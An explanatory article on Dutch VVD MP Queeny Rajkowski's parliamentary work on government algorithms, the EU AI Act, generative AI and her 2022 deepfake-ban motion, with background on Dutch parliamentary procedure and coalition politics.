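# Queeny Rajkowski on AI regulation, algorithms and cybersecurity in the Dutch parliament

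## Rajkowski's role in parliament and what a Dutch MP can do

Queeny Rajkowski (born 1988) has been a member of the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) since March 2021, with two periods of leave. The House is the directly elected lower house of parliament and has 150 members. Rajkowski belongs to the People's Party for Freedom and Democracy (VVD), a liberal-conservative party, and for several years she was the spokesperson for its MPs on digital affairs. Her proposals from those years concern the algorithms that Dutch public bodies use, rules for AI and for deepfakes (AI-made images, sound or video in which a person seems to say or do something they did not), and the security of Dutch networks against hackers and risky foreign suppliers.

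### Career and portfolios

Rajkowski studied public administration at Leiden University and sat on Utrecht's city council from March 2014 to February 2021. Her subjects there included safety, jobs and income. Her link with the digital sector came from her work at Valtech, a digital agency she joined in 2016. She later became its head of learning and development, a post in staff training rather than engineering.

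Rajkowski was thirteenth on the VVD's list in the general election of March 2021. Dutch voters choose a candidate on a party list, but most seats go to candidates in list order. The VVD won 34 seats, so she was elected mainly because of her place on the list, not her own 3,246 votes. She was re-elected from twelfth place in both 2023 and 2025, when the party won 24 and 22 seats.

Her first portfolio covered digitalisation, government IT, telecommunications, cybersecurity and the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD). She held it until 7 December 2023, when she went on leave. On 29 March 2024 she resumed digitalisation, cybersecurity and the AIVD, and took on childcare.

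That second spell was short. After Prime Minister Dick Schoof's cabinet took office in July 2024, some VVD MPs became ministers, former ministers returned to the House, and the party redistributed its subjects, according to the Curaçao Chronicle's *Aukje de Vries appointed as VVD spokesperson for Kingdom Relations* (2024). Rajkowski received asylum, migration and racism, and kept the AIVD. Her new portfolio began that September, according to ECP's *Meest Digibewuste Kamerlid 2024* (2024). About a year later, she sat on the committees for asylum and migration, education, the interior and justice, but not the one for digital affairs, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' profile of her at the time, *Queeny Rajkowski*.

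In November 2025, after the October election, the VVD gave Rajkowski a full seat on the Committee for Digital Affairs. On 3 December she swapped places with her colleague Wendel and became a substitute member, as the Tweede Kamer's *Regeling van werkzaamheden* (2025) shows. She still held the digital brief again in early 2026 and spoke for the VVD in the digital budget debate on 2 March.

Rajkowski is a sitting MP. Descriptions of her as a former MP are wrong and probably stem from her leave from 31 March to 20 July 2026. The Tweede Kamer's *Mededelingen* (2026) records the leave and the swearing-in of Ruud Verkuijlen as her replacement. Such leave lasts sixteen weeks, after which the member regains the seat without a new election. A later version of her profile, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Queeny Rajkowski*, lists 1,771 days as an MP. She had served about 1,714 when the leave began,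 so she had been back for some eight weeks by then. On 16 October 2026, The Hague Insider's *Quiet reshuffle in VVD, new MP for foreign affairs* (2026) reported that the party had given her the foreign affairs portfolio, so she is no longer its digital affairs spokesperson.

### The Committee for Digital Affairs

Dutch MPs do most of their work in committees, each of which follows one policy field and its ministers. Until 2021 digital policy had no committee of its own. The economic affairs committee handled telecom networks, the justice committee handled police data, and the interior committee handled the government's own computer systems. An earlier inquiry had concluded that the House therefore discussed technology piecemeal and lost sight of common themes, such as risks, opportunities and the values at stake. The House set up the standing Committee for Digital Affairs in April 2021 to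 bring these discussions together, according to the IT news site Computable.

Rajkowski had entered the House only weeks before. The committee had 34 members and 30 substitutes. Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party was its first chair. Roelien Kamminga, from Rajkowski's party, took over around the time Alexandra van Huffelen became state secretary (junior minister) for digital affairs in early 2022. Computable expected Van Huffelen to rely heavily on senior officials and thought the committee could show them that parliament took the subject seriously.

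A committee can also appoint one or two of its members as rapporteurs to carry out a task. On 4 October 2022 Rajkowski proposed such a task for the 2023 budgets, and the committee agreed by email three days later. She and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66 became budget rapporteurs for the debate of 14 November. Ten parties backed the plan, including the PVV on the right and the Socialist Party on the left, and the others did not reply, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Besluitenlijst van de e-mailprocedure van vrijdag 7 oktober 2022* (2022).

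Budget rapporteurs' work is less partisan than most parliamentary work. According to a review of rapporteurships by House staff for the Tweede Kamer (2024), two MPs study the draft budget in depth before the debate and report their findings and recommendations to the committee, which then decides together what to raise with the minister. The model grew out of the education committee's practice from 2013 on and was a response to MPs' complaint that they received too much paper and too little information on whether policies worked. One rapporteur should come from the coalition and one from the opposition. Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz both belonged to governing parties, so their pairing lacked that check, although the opposition parties that replied had no objection.

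ECP, a Dutch platform for the information society, gives a yearly prize to the "most digitally aware MP", and in 2024 Rajkowski was one of six nominees. The jury wrote that she had worked on digitalisation for three years, focusing on innovation and the security it needs, and was handing most of this work to colleagues. The prize went to Barbara Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA for the second year running. The jury praised Kathmann's knowledge and enthusiasm, and called her a stable factor in the committee and the person to approach on digital questions. It had considered the nominees' efforts in 2023 and 2024 and the make-up of the committee at the time. These criteria hardly favoured Rajkowski, who had been on leave for part of that period and had just changed subjects. The jury did not rank the other nominees or criticise Rajkowski's work in its report.

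### From an MP's wish to government policy

An MP who wants the government to do something usually starts in a **committee debate**. On 10 June 2026, for example, eleven MPs from eleven parties questioned the foreign minister for an evening. MPs cannot submit motions in these debates, but they can press a minister for a promise, which is often the quickest result they can get.

An MP who is not satisfied with the minister's answer can ask for a **two-minute debate**, a plenary session in which each speaker has two minutes. The House puts the debate on the agenda and names a first speaker, such as Kathmann after a committee debate on digital inclusion in September 2025. The foreign affairs debate of June 2026 was followed by a two-minute debate the next day. Kati Piri, the first speaker, had a motion ready, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Raad Buitenlandse Zaken d.d. 15 juni 2026* (2026).

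A **motion** is a short text in a fixed format that the House votes on. It opens with findings ("noting that..."), gives reasons ("considering that..."), makes its request to the government, and closes with a formula returning the House to the order of the day. In the Tweede Kamer's *Raad Buitenlandse Zaken d.d. 14 april 2025* (2025), two MPs use this form to ask the government to press Israel for an independent international investigation into attacks on aid workers. The wording of the request matters most, because "investigate whether" binds a minister to far less than "draft a bill", which Rajkowski requested in her 2022 deepfake motion.

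Before the vote, the minister advises the House on each motion. "Judgment of the House" (*oordeel Kamer*) means that the government finds the text acceptable and leaves the choice to MPs. *Ontraden* means that the minister advises against the motion. Ministers can also call a motion premature or unnecessary. They often leave the decision to the House only on condition that the motion is interpreted narrowly. An MP who accepts that interpretation improves the motion's chances of passing but limits what it will achieve.

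The vote follows later, usually on a Tuesday. Parties normally vote as blocs, and the chair counts each at its full number of seats unless a member asks for a roll call. A motion needs 76 votes when all 150 members are counted. The MP can postpone the motion, even moments before the vote, to wait for a letter from the minister or to look for more support. The Christian Democrats (CDA) did so with a foreign affairs motion on 4 February 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Regeling van werkzaamheden (stemmingen)* (2026).

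Many proposals lapse without being voted down. In the late summer of 2026, the chair announced that thirty held-over motions had lapsed, along with some sixty planned debates that the House had never held. The list in the Tweede Kamer's *Mededelingen* (2026) includes debates on a national AI plan, on what AI means for society, and on a faulty and discriminatory algorithm for estimating whether suspects would reoffend.

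A motion carries political weight but is not legally binding. If one passes, the minister reports by letter on its implementation. The minister may carry it out in full, carry out a milder version, point to something the ministry was already doing, or refuse and explain why. The House can then ask questions, adopt a sharper motion or withdraw its confidence in the minister, though it will not take that last step over an algorithm register. The vote alone is therefore weak evidence that a proposal changed anything.

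MPs also have stronger instruments. An amendment changes the text of a bill or a budget, and once the bill becomes law the government has to apply it. MPs can write their own bills, which takes years, or set out a plan in an initiative memorandum, as Kathmann and NSC MP Jesse Six Dijkstra did in 2024 with a strategy for a Dutch cloud. They can also send ministers written questions.

### The VVD as a governing party

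The VVD has been in government throughout Rajkowski's time in the House, but its coalitions have varied a great deal in strength.

| Cabinet | In office | Governing parties | Seats of 150 | Rajkowski's main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutte III (caretaker) | until January 2022 | VVD, D66, CDA, ChristenUnie | 78 after the 2021 election | digital affairs |
| Rutte IV | January 2022 to July 2024 | VVD, D66, CDA, ChristenUnie | 77 at the start, 41 after the 2023 election | digital affairs |
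| Schoof | July 2024 to February 2026 | PVV, VVD, NSC, BBB | 88 at the start | asylum and migration |
| Jetten | since February 2026 | D66, VVD, CDA | 66 | digital affairs, later foreign affairs |

For most of her years on the digital portfolio, the coalition had a narrow majority, so a motion passed if all four coalition parties supported it. A coalition MP can also find out more easily beforehand what a minister will accept, especially when they belong to the same party. Under Rutte IV, the VVD held the ministry of justice and security, which coordinates cybersecurity, while Van Huffelen, who was responsible for the government's algorithms, came from D66. According to an overview by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, the VVD kept the justice ministry under Schoof and a PVV state secretary became responsible for digitalisation.

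Belonging to a governing party also constrains an MP. The party has signed a coalition agreement, and its MPs are reluctant to submit motions that would embarrass their own ministers or break a deal with a partner. They tend to ask for things the cabinet can accept. A coalition MP can therefore be expected to have a high share of her motions adopted, which makes a high adoption rate weak evidence that Rajkowski persuaded anyone who disagreed.

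Governments were also caretakers for much of this period. Rutte IV fell in July 2023 and stayed on for another year. The Schoof cabinet lost the PVV in June 2025 and NSC in August, leaving only the VVD and the farmers' party BBB, as DutchNews.nl reported in *Schoof patches up Dutch cabinet after NSC leave nine empty seats* (2025). A caretaker cabinet handles current business but often leaves contested choices to its successor, so an adopted motion can wait a long time.

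The cabinet of Rob Jetten, which took office on 23 February 2026, has six VVD ministers out of eighteen, according to Jetten's final report on the formation, the Tweede Kamer's *Eindverslag* (2026). It has no majority. The Tweede Kamer's *Zetelverdeling plenaire zaal* (2026) lists 26 seats for D66, 22 for the VVD and 18 for the CDA in January 2026. A VVD motion backed by all three parties therefore still needs ten more votes to pass. Either GroenLinks-PvdA, with 20 seats, or the PVV, with 19, could supply them, but the two parties would want very different things in return.

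## Her positions on the government's own use of algorithms and AI

Rajkowski's own record on the government's use of algorithms and AI is thin, consisting mainly of a motion she co-signed in 2021, a speech in March 2022 and a short call in March 2026 for more AI in the civil service. Other VVD MPs spoke for the party in the main debates on the subject, in early 2023 and early 2025.

### The childcare benefits scandal and its aftermath

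Dutch parents can get part of their childcare costs back from the state. The tax authority, which paid this benefit, used a computer model to pick out applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. Such a score is a statistical guess that can justify a closer look but is not evidence of fraud.

Computable reported that officials trusted computer models of this kind for years and that the authorities wrongly labelled tens of thousands of people as fraudsters. Some of the algorithms were prone to ethnic profiling. In summer 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) concluded that parts of the tax authority's working method between 2014 and 2018 were discriminatory and unlawful. The AP later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of applicants' nationality, according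 to Computable. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

That spring the House adopted a motion by Jesse Klaver of GroenLinks and Lilianne Ploumen of the Labour Party (PvdA) to stop the use of discriminatory algorithms as soon as possible. Only the PVV, FVD and JA21 voted against it, so the VVD was in favour. MPs also wanted a public register in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use, and Dassen, Leijten and colleagues (2021) asked the government to make registration compulsory. *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s* (Van Baarle, Den Haan and Simons, 2021) called for checks on discrimination and stronger supervision of algorithms by existing regulators.

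The other main safeguard is the IAMA, a human rights impact assessment for algorithms. Shortly before the central register opened, a large majority backed a motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz asking central government to register every new high-risk algorithm and put it through an IAMA. Dekker-Abdulaziz proposed this because public bodies were making little use of either instrument, Computable reported.

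### What Rajkowski said and signed

In October 2021 Rajkowski co-signed a motion about the government's guide to "non-discrimination by design", which gives practical advice on keeping discrimination out of algorithms. The motion, *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s* (Van Baarle, Den Haan and colleagues, 2021), asked the government to find out, a year after distributing the guide, whether public bodies knew it and followed its advice. It created no new duty. Rajkowski did not sign the motions on compulsory registration and stronger supervision, but this does not prove that she opposed them.

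Rajkowski made her fullest statement in a committee debate on 22 March 2022, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022). The AP was about to become the watchdog for algorithms. She argued that AI affects every sector, so the AP should share the work with sector regulators. These bodies already cooperated informally, and she asked State Secretary Van Huffelen whether they could do so more formally.

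There is a good case for this, since a financial regulator understands credit models better than a privacy regulator does. The risk is that several regulators share a task and none has the final say. Funding was another problem. Kathmann, then of the PvdA, pointed out in the same debate that the AP had asked for €100 million and the cabinet was offering an extra €8 million. Rajkowski did not discuss the budget in her speech.

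Stephan van Baarle of DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination, then asked her to go further. European privacy law already requires organisations to build privacy into their systems from the start. Van Baarle wanted Dutch law to require the same for non-discrimination, because public bodies can ignore a guide. Rajkowski called the idea interesting and added a safeguard from the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), a government advisory body. Under this safeguard, people to whom an algorithm is applied should be able to report back to its makers, so that the makers learn from unforeseen bad outcomes. She also suggested that the existing guide and the previous state secretary's promises might already cover Van Baarle's point.

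When Van Baarle pressed her, she gave two reasons for hesitating. Discrimination was already illegal, so she was unsure what a further legal duty would add. She also wanted to know who would check compliance, since municipalities were responsible for their own algorithms but short of experts. She said she understood the request but could not yet give a conclusive answer.

Her first reason is the weaker one, because discrimination was already illegal when the tax authority was scoring parents, and the ban did not prevent it. A ban mostly helps people after the damage, if they find out about it, whereas a design duty forces an organisation to take precautions beforehand. The question of who would check is harder to answer, because a duty that nobody can enforce may achieve no more than the guide did.

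In this exchange, Rajkowski came closest to treating a safeguard as too burdensome, but she did not reject it. Her speech also shows why she was wary of rules that people find unclear. Grid operators were refusing to tell municipalities which homes had a gas connection because they feared breaking privacy law, or were asking for payment. She said some 350 municipalities were each dealing with this problem separately, and she asked Van Huffelen to explain to both sides what the law allowed.

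A month later, Rajkowski took over a VVD plan for algorithms and withdrew it in the same sentence of a letter, *Brief van het lid Rajkowski houdende overname en intrekking van de initiatiefnota* (2022). In the plan, *Menselijke grip op algoritmen* (2019), her predecessor Middendorp had argued that the Netherlands should use the great possibilities of algorithms without leaving people in a "digital jungle" where algorithms steer them without their noticing. The letter gives no reason for the withdrawal. Middendorp had left the House, so she may simply have been dealing with work he had left unfinished.

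### The 2023 debates and the VVD's votes

Rajkowski did not take part in the committee debate on government algorithms of 15 February 2023. Her colleague Hawre Rahimi spoke for the VVD and said he was now responsible for digital affairs and digital government. When Kathmann asked him about the EU AI Act, he replied that it was not in his portfolio. The party had evidently divided digital policy among its MPs, and Rahimi's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) are evidence of the VVD's position rather than Rajkowski's.

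Rahimi considered algorithms indispensable. He argued that without them the state would need hundreds of thousands of civil servants to make its decisions, and that even an automatic speeding fine depends on an algorithm. He wanted public bodies to register their algorithms before the end of 2024 and explain them in ordinary language. He also wanted regular checks, similar to the yearly audit of a municipality's accounts, so that politicians would stop reacting to one incident after another.

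Leijten of the Socialist Party (SP) asked Rahimi when the government should and should not use an algorithm. She mentioned automated decisions about people's income and profiling to detect fraud. Rahimi said he could not answer until the algorithms were visible. Leijten objected that the government was meanwhile using many of them simply because the technology existed, sometimes without convincing evidence that they led to better decisions than professionals would make on their own.

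MPs also disagreed about the AP's new role. The Christian Democrat Evert Jan Slootweg thought it looked more like that of a centre of expertise than a regulator, and Rahimi agreed with Kathmann that a regulator needs strong enforcement powers. Van Huffelen maintained that the AP had enough powers and cited the fine it had imposed on the tax authority.

The Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* shows that Rahimi again spoke for the VVD in the two-minute debate of 28 March and submitted no motions. The House voted on ten motions by other MPs on 4 April. The results below come from the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023).

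| Request to the government | Submitted by | VVD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage research on AI safety | Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) | for | adopted unanimously |
| End the blanket exemption of law enforcement algorithms from the register | Leijten (SP) | against | adopted |
| Equip the AP to supervise how algorithms work and what they contain | Leijten (SP) | against | rejected |
| Define "high-risk algorithm", list all those in government use and register them | Van Baarle (DENK), Kathmann (PvdA) | against | rejected |
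| Draft model contracts with anti-discrimination clauses for outsourced algorithms | Van Baarle, Kathmann | against | rejected |
| Include compulsory safeguards against discrimination when applying the AI Act | Van Baarle, Kathmann | against | rejected |
| Make registration of high-risk algorithms compulsory within the year, whatever the AI Act says | Van Baarle, Kathmann | against | rejected |
| Ensure within two years that public bodies tell people which data and algorithms they used for a decision | Slootweg (CDA) | for | adopted unanimously |
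| Strengthen people's legal position against faulty decisions based on algorithms | Slootweg (CDA) | for | adopted unanimously |
| Study whether expert teams with full access to an algorithm can help fight discrimination | Kathmann and others | for | adopted |

The VVD voted against six of the ten motions, including every one that would have tightened the register or the supervision of algorithms. It did vote for Slootweg's motion on informing people, which imposed a new duty on every public body and set a deadline.

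Coalition politics explains part of the pattern. The VVD and the CDA voted the same way on all ten motions, and the other two governing parties, D66 and ChristenUnie, joined them in rejecting four. Timing probably mattered too, because the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Dekker-Abdulaziz asked Van Baarle whether a Dutch definition of "high-risk" should match the European one. Van Baarle feared that a definition based on a list of sectors would miss some discriminatory systems.

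The VVD's votes seem inconsistent with Rahimi's earlier argument that MPs could not judge which algorithms were acceptable until all of them were visible. The party voted against an overview of high-risk algorithms and against compulsory registration. It may have preferred to put pressure on public bodies first, but Rahimi did not explain this in his speech on the motions. Because parties vote as blocs, it is also hard to tell from the votes what Rajkowski herself thought.

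### How full the register is

In March 2023, MPs disagreed about how many algorithms the register contained. Van Baarle said 28 and Rahimi said 109. They were probably counting different things, as 28 was the number from the ministries and 109 seems to have been the total for all public bodies. The ministries had reported 86 algorithms to the Netherlands Court of Audit, so about a third of their known algorithms were in the register. GroenLinks MP Kauthar Bouchallikh said that some high-risk systems, such as those used to detect fraud, were missing and that the government had not yet carried out a single IAMA.

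Registration was still an issue two years later. Rajkowski was by then responsible for asylum, and her colleague Buijsse represented the VVD in the committee debate of January 2025, according to the Eerste Kamer. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* lists a motion that Six Dijkstra submitted after the debate, asking for a letter on each ministry's progress in registering high-risk AI and other influential algorithms. Kathmann and Six Dijkstra also proposed that the government always inform people when a partly automated risk selection had led to a decision about them. Slootweg's motion, which passed unanimously, had asked for something very similar almost two years earlier.

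The 2023 figures are too old to show how many algorithms are in the register now, or whether the government met its target of registering high-risk algorithms by the end of 2025. Even a newer total would not show whether it met the target, because working out what share is missing requires a complete list of the high-risk algorithms in use. Van Baarle and Kathmann asked for such a list in 2023.

### AI for civil servants

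Rajkowski returned to the subject on 2 March 2026, at the end of a budget speech that dealt mostly with data leaks. She wanted to use AI to raise productivity in central government, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2026). She said that Dutch productivity had been growing too slowly for years, that fewer people were available for work and were working fewer hours, and that the government kept taking on more tasks. She concluded that the only way forward was to work smarter. She described AI as a serious tool for supporting civil servants, speeding up processes and reducing errors, which would leave more time to serve the public. She asked the state secretary how he would speed this up.

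Eric van der Burg, a fellow VVD member who had been state secretary for a week, first referred to the government's digitalisation strategy, which included investment in infrastructure, IT specialists and civil servants' skills. He then named tools that were available or on their way: a transcription tool, chatbots and the AI assistant vlam.ai. Seven ministries were going to explore using vlam.ai to answer common questions more easily. The justice ministry was not taking part because it had its own solutions. JA21 MP Van den Berg wanted a common approach within months, but Van der Burg asked for time to settle in.

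The answer contained no productivity target, deadline or estimate of the hours these tools would save. Van den Berg quoted the finance minister's reply that the coalition agreement had set aside no extra funds for AI, although existing budgets could pay for pilots. Rajkowski did not press the point. She had prepared three motions, dropped two because she was satisfied with the answers, and submitted one on help for victims of data leaks.

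Her call for more AI is consistent with her earlier support for safeguards. A tool that transcribes a meeting carries far less risk than a model that selects parents for a fraud investigation, so it is reasonable to want quick adoption of transcription tools and strict rules for fraud models. She had already raised the concern about scarce staff in 2022, when she argued against building a government cloud partly because the state needed its few IT specialists for other problems.

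But she did not say where the line between the two kinds of use should run. This part of her speech did not mention the register, the IAMA, the regulators or the feedback from citizens that she had recommended in 2022. Emiel van Dijk of the PVV wanted to use AI to shrink the civil service, but he at least made strict demands for transparent algorithms. Rajkowski expects AI to reduce errors, but this needs testing for each use, since the childcare benefits scandal showed how one faulty system can repeat the same mistake across thousands of cases. Even an assistant that only answers common questions can do harm if it gets a benefit rule wrong and an official passes the answer on to a parent unchecked.

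## Her positions on the EU AI Act, generative AI and deepfakes

Rajkowski's most far-reaching proposal on AI was a November 2022 motion asking for a ban on deepfake technology. The House adopted it by a large majority, but the government declined to write a bill. Her other requests while the EU was negotiating the AI Act were milder.

### The AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, have to show beforehand that their product meets the requirements. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes, so that people know they are dealing with AI. Most other systems are covered only by voluntary codes of conduct. The bans have applied since February 2025, and separate duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the start date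 for the transparency duties and most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Commission published its draft of the Act in April 2021. The Committee for Digital Affairs sent the government written questions on 10 September and received answers on 15 October, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021). The VVD's questions are in the name of the parliamentary party. As its digital spokesperson, Rajkowski probably contributed to them.

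The VVD accepted that makers of AI systems should meet safety requirements, but its questions in the record of the Tweede Kamer (2021) show that it could not tell how much extra work the documentation duties and the European database of high-risk systems would mean for small firms. It also asked which criteria decided whether a system counted as AI. This matters to small firms because a broad definition can bring fairly ordinary software under the Act.

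The party welcomed the plan for "regulatory sandboxes", where small firms can test a system under a regulator's oversight. It also asked whether a single national regulator would prevent gaps in supervision, according to the Tweede Kamer. Six months later, Rajkowski wanted the AP to share supervision with sector regulators. The two ideas are compatible if the AP coordinates the others, but the emphasis had changed.

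In September 2022 the government presented the draft AI Act to a small-business panel that included consultants who build AI systems and start-up investors. It asked them whether they could tell when a system was high-risk and what its maker then had to do. According to *Verslag MKB toets AI Act d.d. 22 september 2022* (2022), the participants seemed to see the meeting partly as a chance to learn about the Act, which suggests that small firms were still finding out what it would involve.

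That December the Dutch government (2022) reported that the member states had adopted most of its wishes in their joint position, including on the definition of AI and on innovation. At Dutch request, they had made the sandboxes more useful for learning and required public bodies to register their use of high-risk AI. The Dutch position reflected the VVD's concerns, but it is hard to say how much the party's questions contributed. The registration duty went further than the VVD wanted nationally, since four months later it voted against introducing a compulsory national register without waiting for the Act.

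In July 2023, during the last phase of negotiations on the AI Act, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) asked the cabinet to work for a European ban on "disruptive" recommendation algorithms, for instance through the Act. They argued that existing EU rules for online platforms did too little about algorithms that endanger democracy. The motion passed on 6 July without the support of the CDA, a coalition partner, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Desinformatie en onlineplatformen*. The final Act bans AI that causes significant harm through manipulative techniques, but it does not ban recommendation algorithms as such. Rajkowski's 2023 motions on the Act do not mention facial recognition, one of the most disputed subjects in the negotiations.

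### Generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The House's interest in AI was still modest around that time, and only four MPs, including Rajkowski, attended the committee debate on it (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

In March 2023 Rajkowski (2023) submitted a motion in which she noted that the AI Act might take some time. She asked the cabinet to list the harm that AI could do to Dutch society, ask organisations what they were already doing to reduce the risks, and report back by the summer. The second request depended on goodwill, because organisations faced no consequences for doing nothing. On 4 April Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) replaced the motion with a joint version, *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, in which they noted that regulation was falling behind.

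On the same day they submitted a second joint motion, this time with the D66 MP as first signatory. In *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski*, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) argued that using new AI products in government work could be very valuable but also carried risks. They asked for a single government vision on the use, potential and risks of products such as generative AI. The House adopted the motion by a large majority.

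The vision appeared on 18 January 2024, while Rajkowski was on leave. In the accompanying letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024), ministers presented it as their response to the motion. The government promised to consider new technology at an early stage and to keep learning and evaluating, with partners at home and abroad. It carried out the motion in the sense that it gave the House the vision requested. It responded less well to Rajkowski's motion requesting a list of harms. In an annex, half a year after that motion's deadline, the government counted the vision towards it too, and described the motions listed there as wholly or partly dealt with.

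In October 2023 Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski asked for an independent team of experts to follow new technology for the government and, ideally, look ahead. State Secretary Van Huffelen had proposed something similar in the newspaper NRC a month earlier. The MPs wanted the team in place by the end of March 2024 and suggested drawing on existing working groups.

Rajkowski's requests were broad enough to include severe risks from advanced AI, such as a loss of human control, but did not name them. The motion that came closest was on AI safety research, which D66 MP Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) submitted alone and the VVD supported. In it, Dekker-Abdulaziz argued for "alignment", which means making AI systems act in line with human values. Rajkowski may have discussed severe risks elsewhere, so her motions alone do not show what she thinks of them.

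### The case for a deepfake ban

Rajkowski argued against deepfakes in the digital budget debate of 14 November 2022. According to the record of the Tweede Kamer, she began with harmless examples: a minister dancing to hip-hop and Prime Minister Mark Rutte singing a Christmas song. She also saw good uses in games and films, where a studio can change a scene afterwards without calling the actor back.

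Rajkowski said that 96% of the deepfake videos online were revenge porn. A documentary had shown the week before that the women in such videos feel ashamed and sometimes feel as if they had been sexually assaulted. She also feared that a fake video could influence an election, or start or worsen a war. She said the VVD was generally optimistic about technology, but for deepfakes it wanted a partial ban and restrictions that were as targeted as possible. She also raised the possibility of an exception for businesses with a legitimate use.

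Rajkowski was also impatient for the government to act. She had asked it to a year earlier, and it had told her to wait for a study by researchers in Tilburg for the WODC, the justice ministry's research centre. The study had been available since January, but the government had still not responded to it. She had started on a bill with her VVD colleague Ulysse Ellian, and thought more experts should look at it because it touched on so many codes of law.

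Justice minister Dilan Yeşilgöz, also of the VVD, promised a response before the end of the year. PVV MP Van Weerdenburg wondered what it could add, since the government's plans against disinformation already covered deepfakes. Rajkowski still submitted her motion after Yeşilgöz replied that much was already possible or illegal and that the government was examining whether it needed more.

### From a mild motion to a broad one

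The first version of her motion asked the government only to explore ways to counter certain forms of deepfake technology and to consider making it a crime to influence elections or political decisions with disinformation. In the Dutch government's *Appreciatie moties ingediend tijdens het Wetgevingsoverleg* (2022), ministers asked her to hold the motion until their response was ready. They considered the second request unnecessary because election law was sufficient and nobody needs the state's permission to spread an opinion.

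Rajkowski instead made the first request much tougher. On 29 November, Rajkowski, Ellian and colleagues (2022) asked in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Rajkowski* for a bill in 2023 that would ban, at the very least, making, offering, distributing, downloading or using deepfake technology, as well as any technology people can use to generate deepfakes. They narrowed the election part to disinformation that uses deepfakes and AI. The signatories came from all four coalition parties, Volt and GroenLinks. The House adopted the motion the same day, with only the PVV and the Party for the Animals voting against (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Begrotingsonderdelen die zien op digitalisering*).

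This text was much broader than the targeted restrictions in her speech. Taken literally, it covers general image generators and perhaps ordinary video-editing software. It has no exception for the film and game studios she had praised two weeks earlier.

The wording came almost verbatim from the Tilburg study, which offered twelve options for regulation. One was to consider whether such a ban was desirable. It suggested limiting the ban to the consumer market, on the grounds that private individuals make nearly all deepfake porn. That limit would have met Rajkowski's concern about businesses. The motion referred to the study's options but left out the limit, and it demanded a ban instead of asking the government to consider one. In the senate the following March, *Motie van het lid Verkerk c.s* (Verkerk, 2023) stayed closer to the study. It asked for research into a ban and called one for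 private citizens defensible.

### Why the government refused

The government replied on 16 June 2023, almost six months late. In the *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2023), Yeşilgöz and Franc Weerwind, the minister for legal protection, shared the concern behind the motion but rejected a general ban.

They mainly argued that the worst deepfakes were already illegal. Publishing sexual images of someone without their consent is a crime, even if the images are fake. Privacy law also forbids most deepfakes of real people made without their consent, except within the home. The ministers and the researchers disagreed about whether criminal law covers making a sexual deepfake without ever showing it to anyone. The researchers thought it did not, because the relevant provision was about secret recording in the physical world. The ministers read the provision more broadly and cited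 a 2021 conviction by a court in The Hague.

The ministers also objected to the ban itself. Banning the technology's use would affect satire, art and science, and so might violate freedom of expression. Banning its supply would be easy to evade, since many providers are abroad or hard to identify and anyone can download the software. The ministers also questioned what the 96% figure could justify. It came from a consultancy that had searched the internet with its own detection software, and it describes the videos the firm found, not the share of users who misuse the technology.

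The free-expression argument is convincing against a motion worded so broadly. The claim that existing law is adequate is weaker, because the same study found that enforcement was complex and usually began after the damage was done, and the ministers acknowledged that victims had trouble using the law. They promised an easily accessible reporting centre for early 2024 and faster removal of illegal material. These measures help victims after publication, whereas Rajkowski had wanted to make the tools harder to get.

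On elections, the ministers relied on an article of the criminal code against tricks that make a vote invalid or send it to the wrong candidate. Their example was a deepfake that misleads people about how to vote. A fake video in which a candidate appears to admit to a crime can change voters' minds, but they still cast valid votes. For such cases the ministers pointed to civil law and to the offences of defamation and slander. The political hoaxes that worried Rajkowski were therefore only partly covered.

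Instead of a ban, the government backed the AI Act's duty to disclose that an image or recording is a deepfake. It said it wanted to meet the aim of Rajkowski's motion in this way, and noted that the VVD had often asked for watermarks. The two ministers, one of them from her own party, therefore did not carry out the motion itself. In the November debate, she had agreed with Leijten that ministers did not always carry out motions.

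Three weeks later, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023), in *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski*, asked the government to get compulsory watermarks onto the agenda of the AI Act negotiations, for AI-generated texts and images that draw on copyrighted sources. The House adopted this motion too, according to the Tweede Kamer. The copyright condition would have been hard to apply, because one can rarely tell from a model's output which sources shaped it. The final Act is simpler and requires providers to mark AI-generated content whatever its sources. But someone who makes a deepfake to hurt a former partner is unlikely to label it, and a label does little for a victim harmed by the image itself.

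### Deepfake law in 2026

The Netherlands still has no general ban on deepfake technology. Criminal law covers sexual deepfakes of real people, and the AI Act adds transparency duties. The Dutch government has told MPs that the EU's Digital Services Act also applies to pornographic deepfakes, because they are usually illegal, and that regulators can act against companies that help create or spread them.

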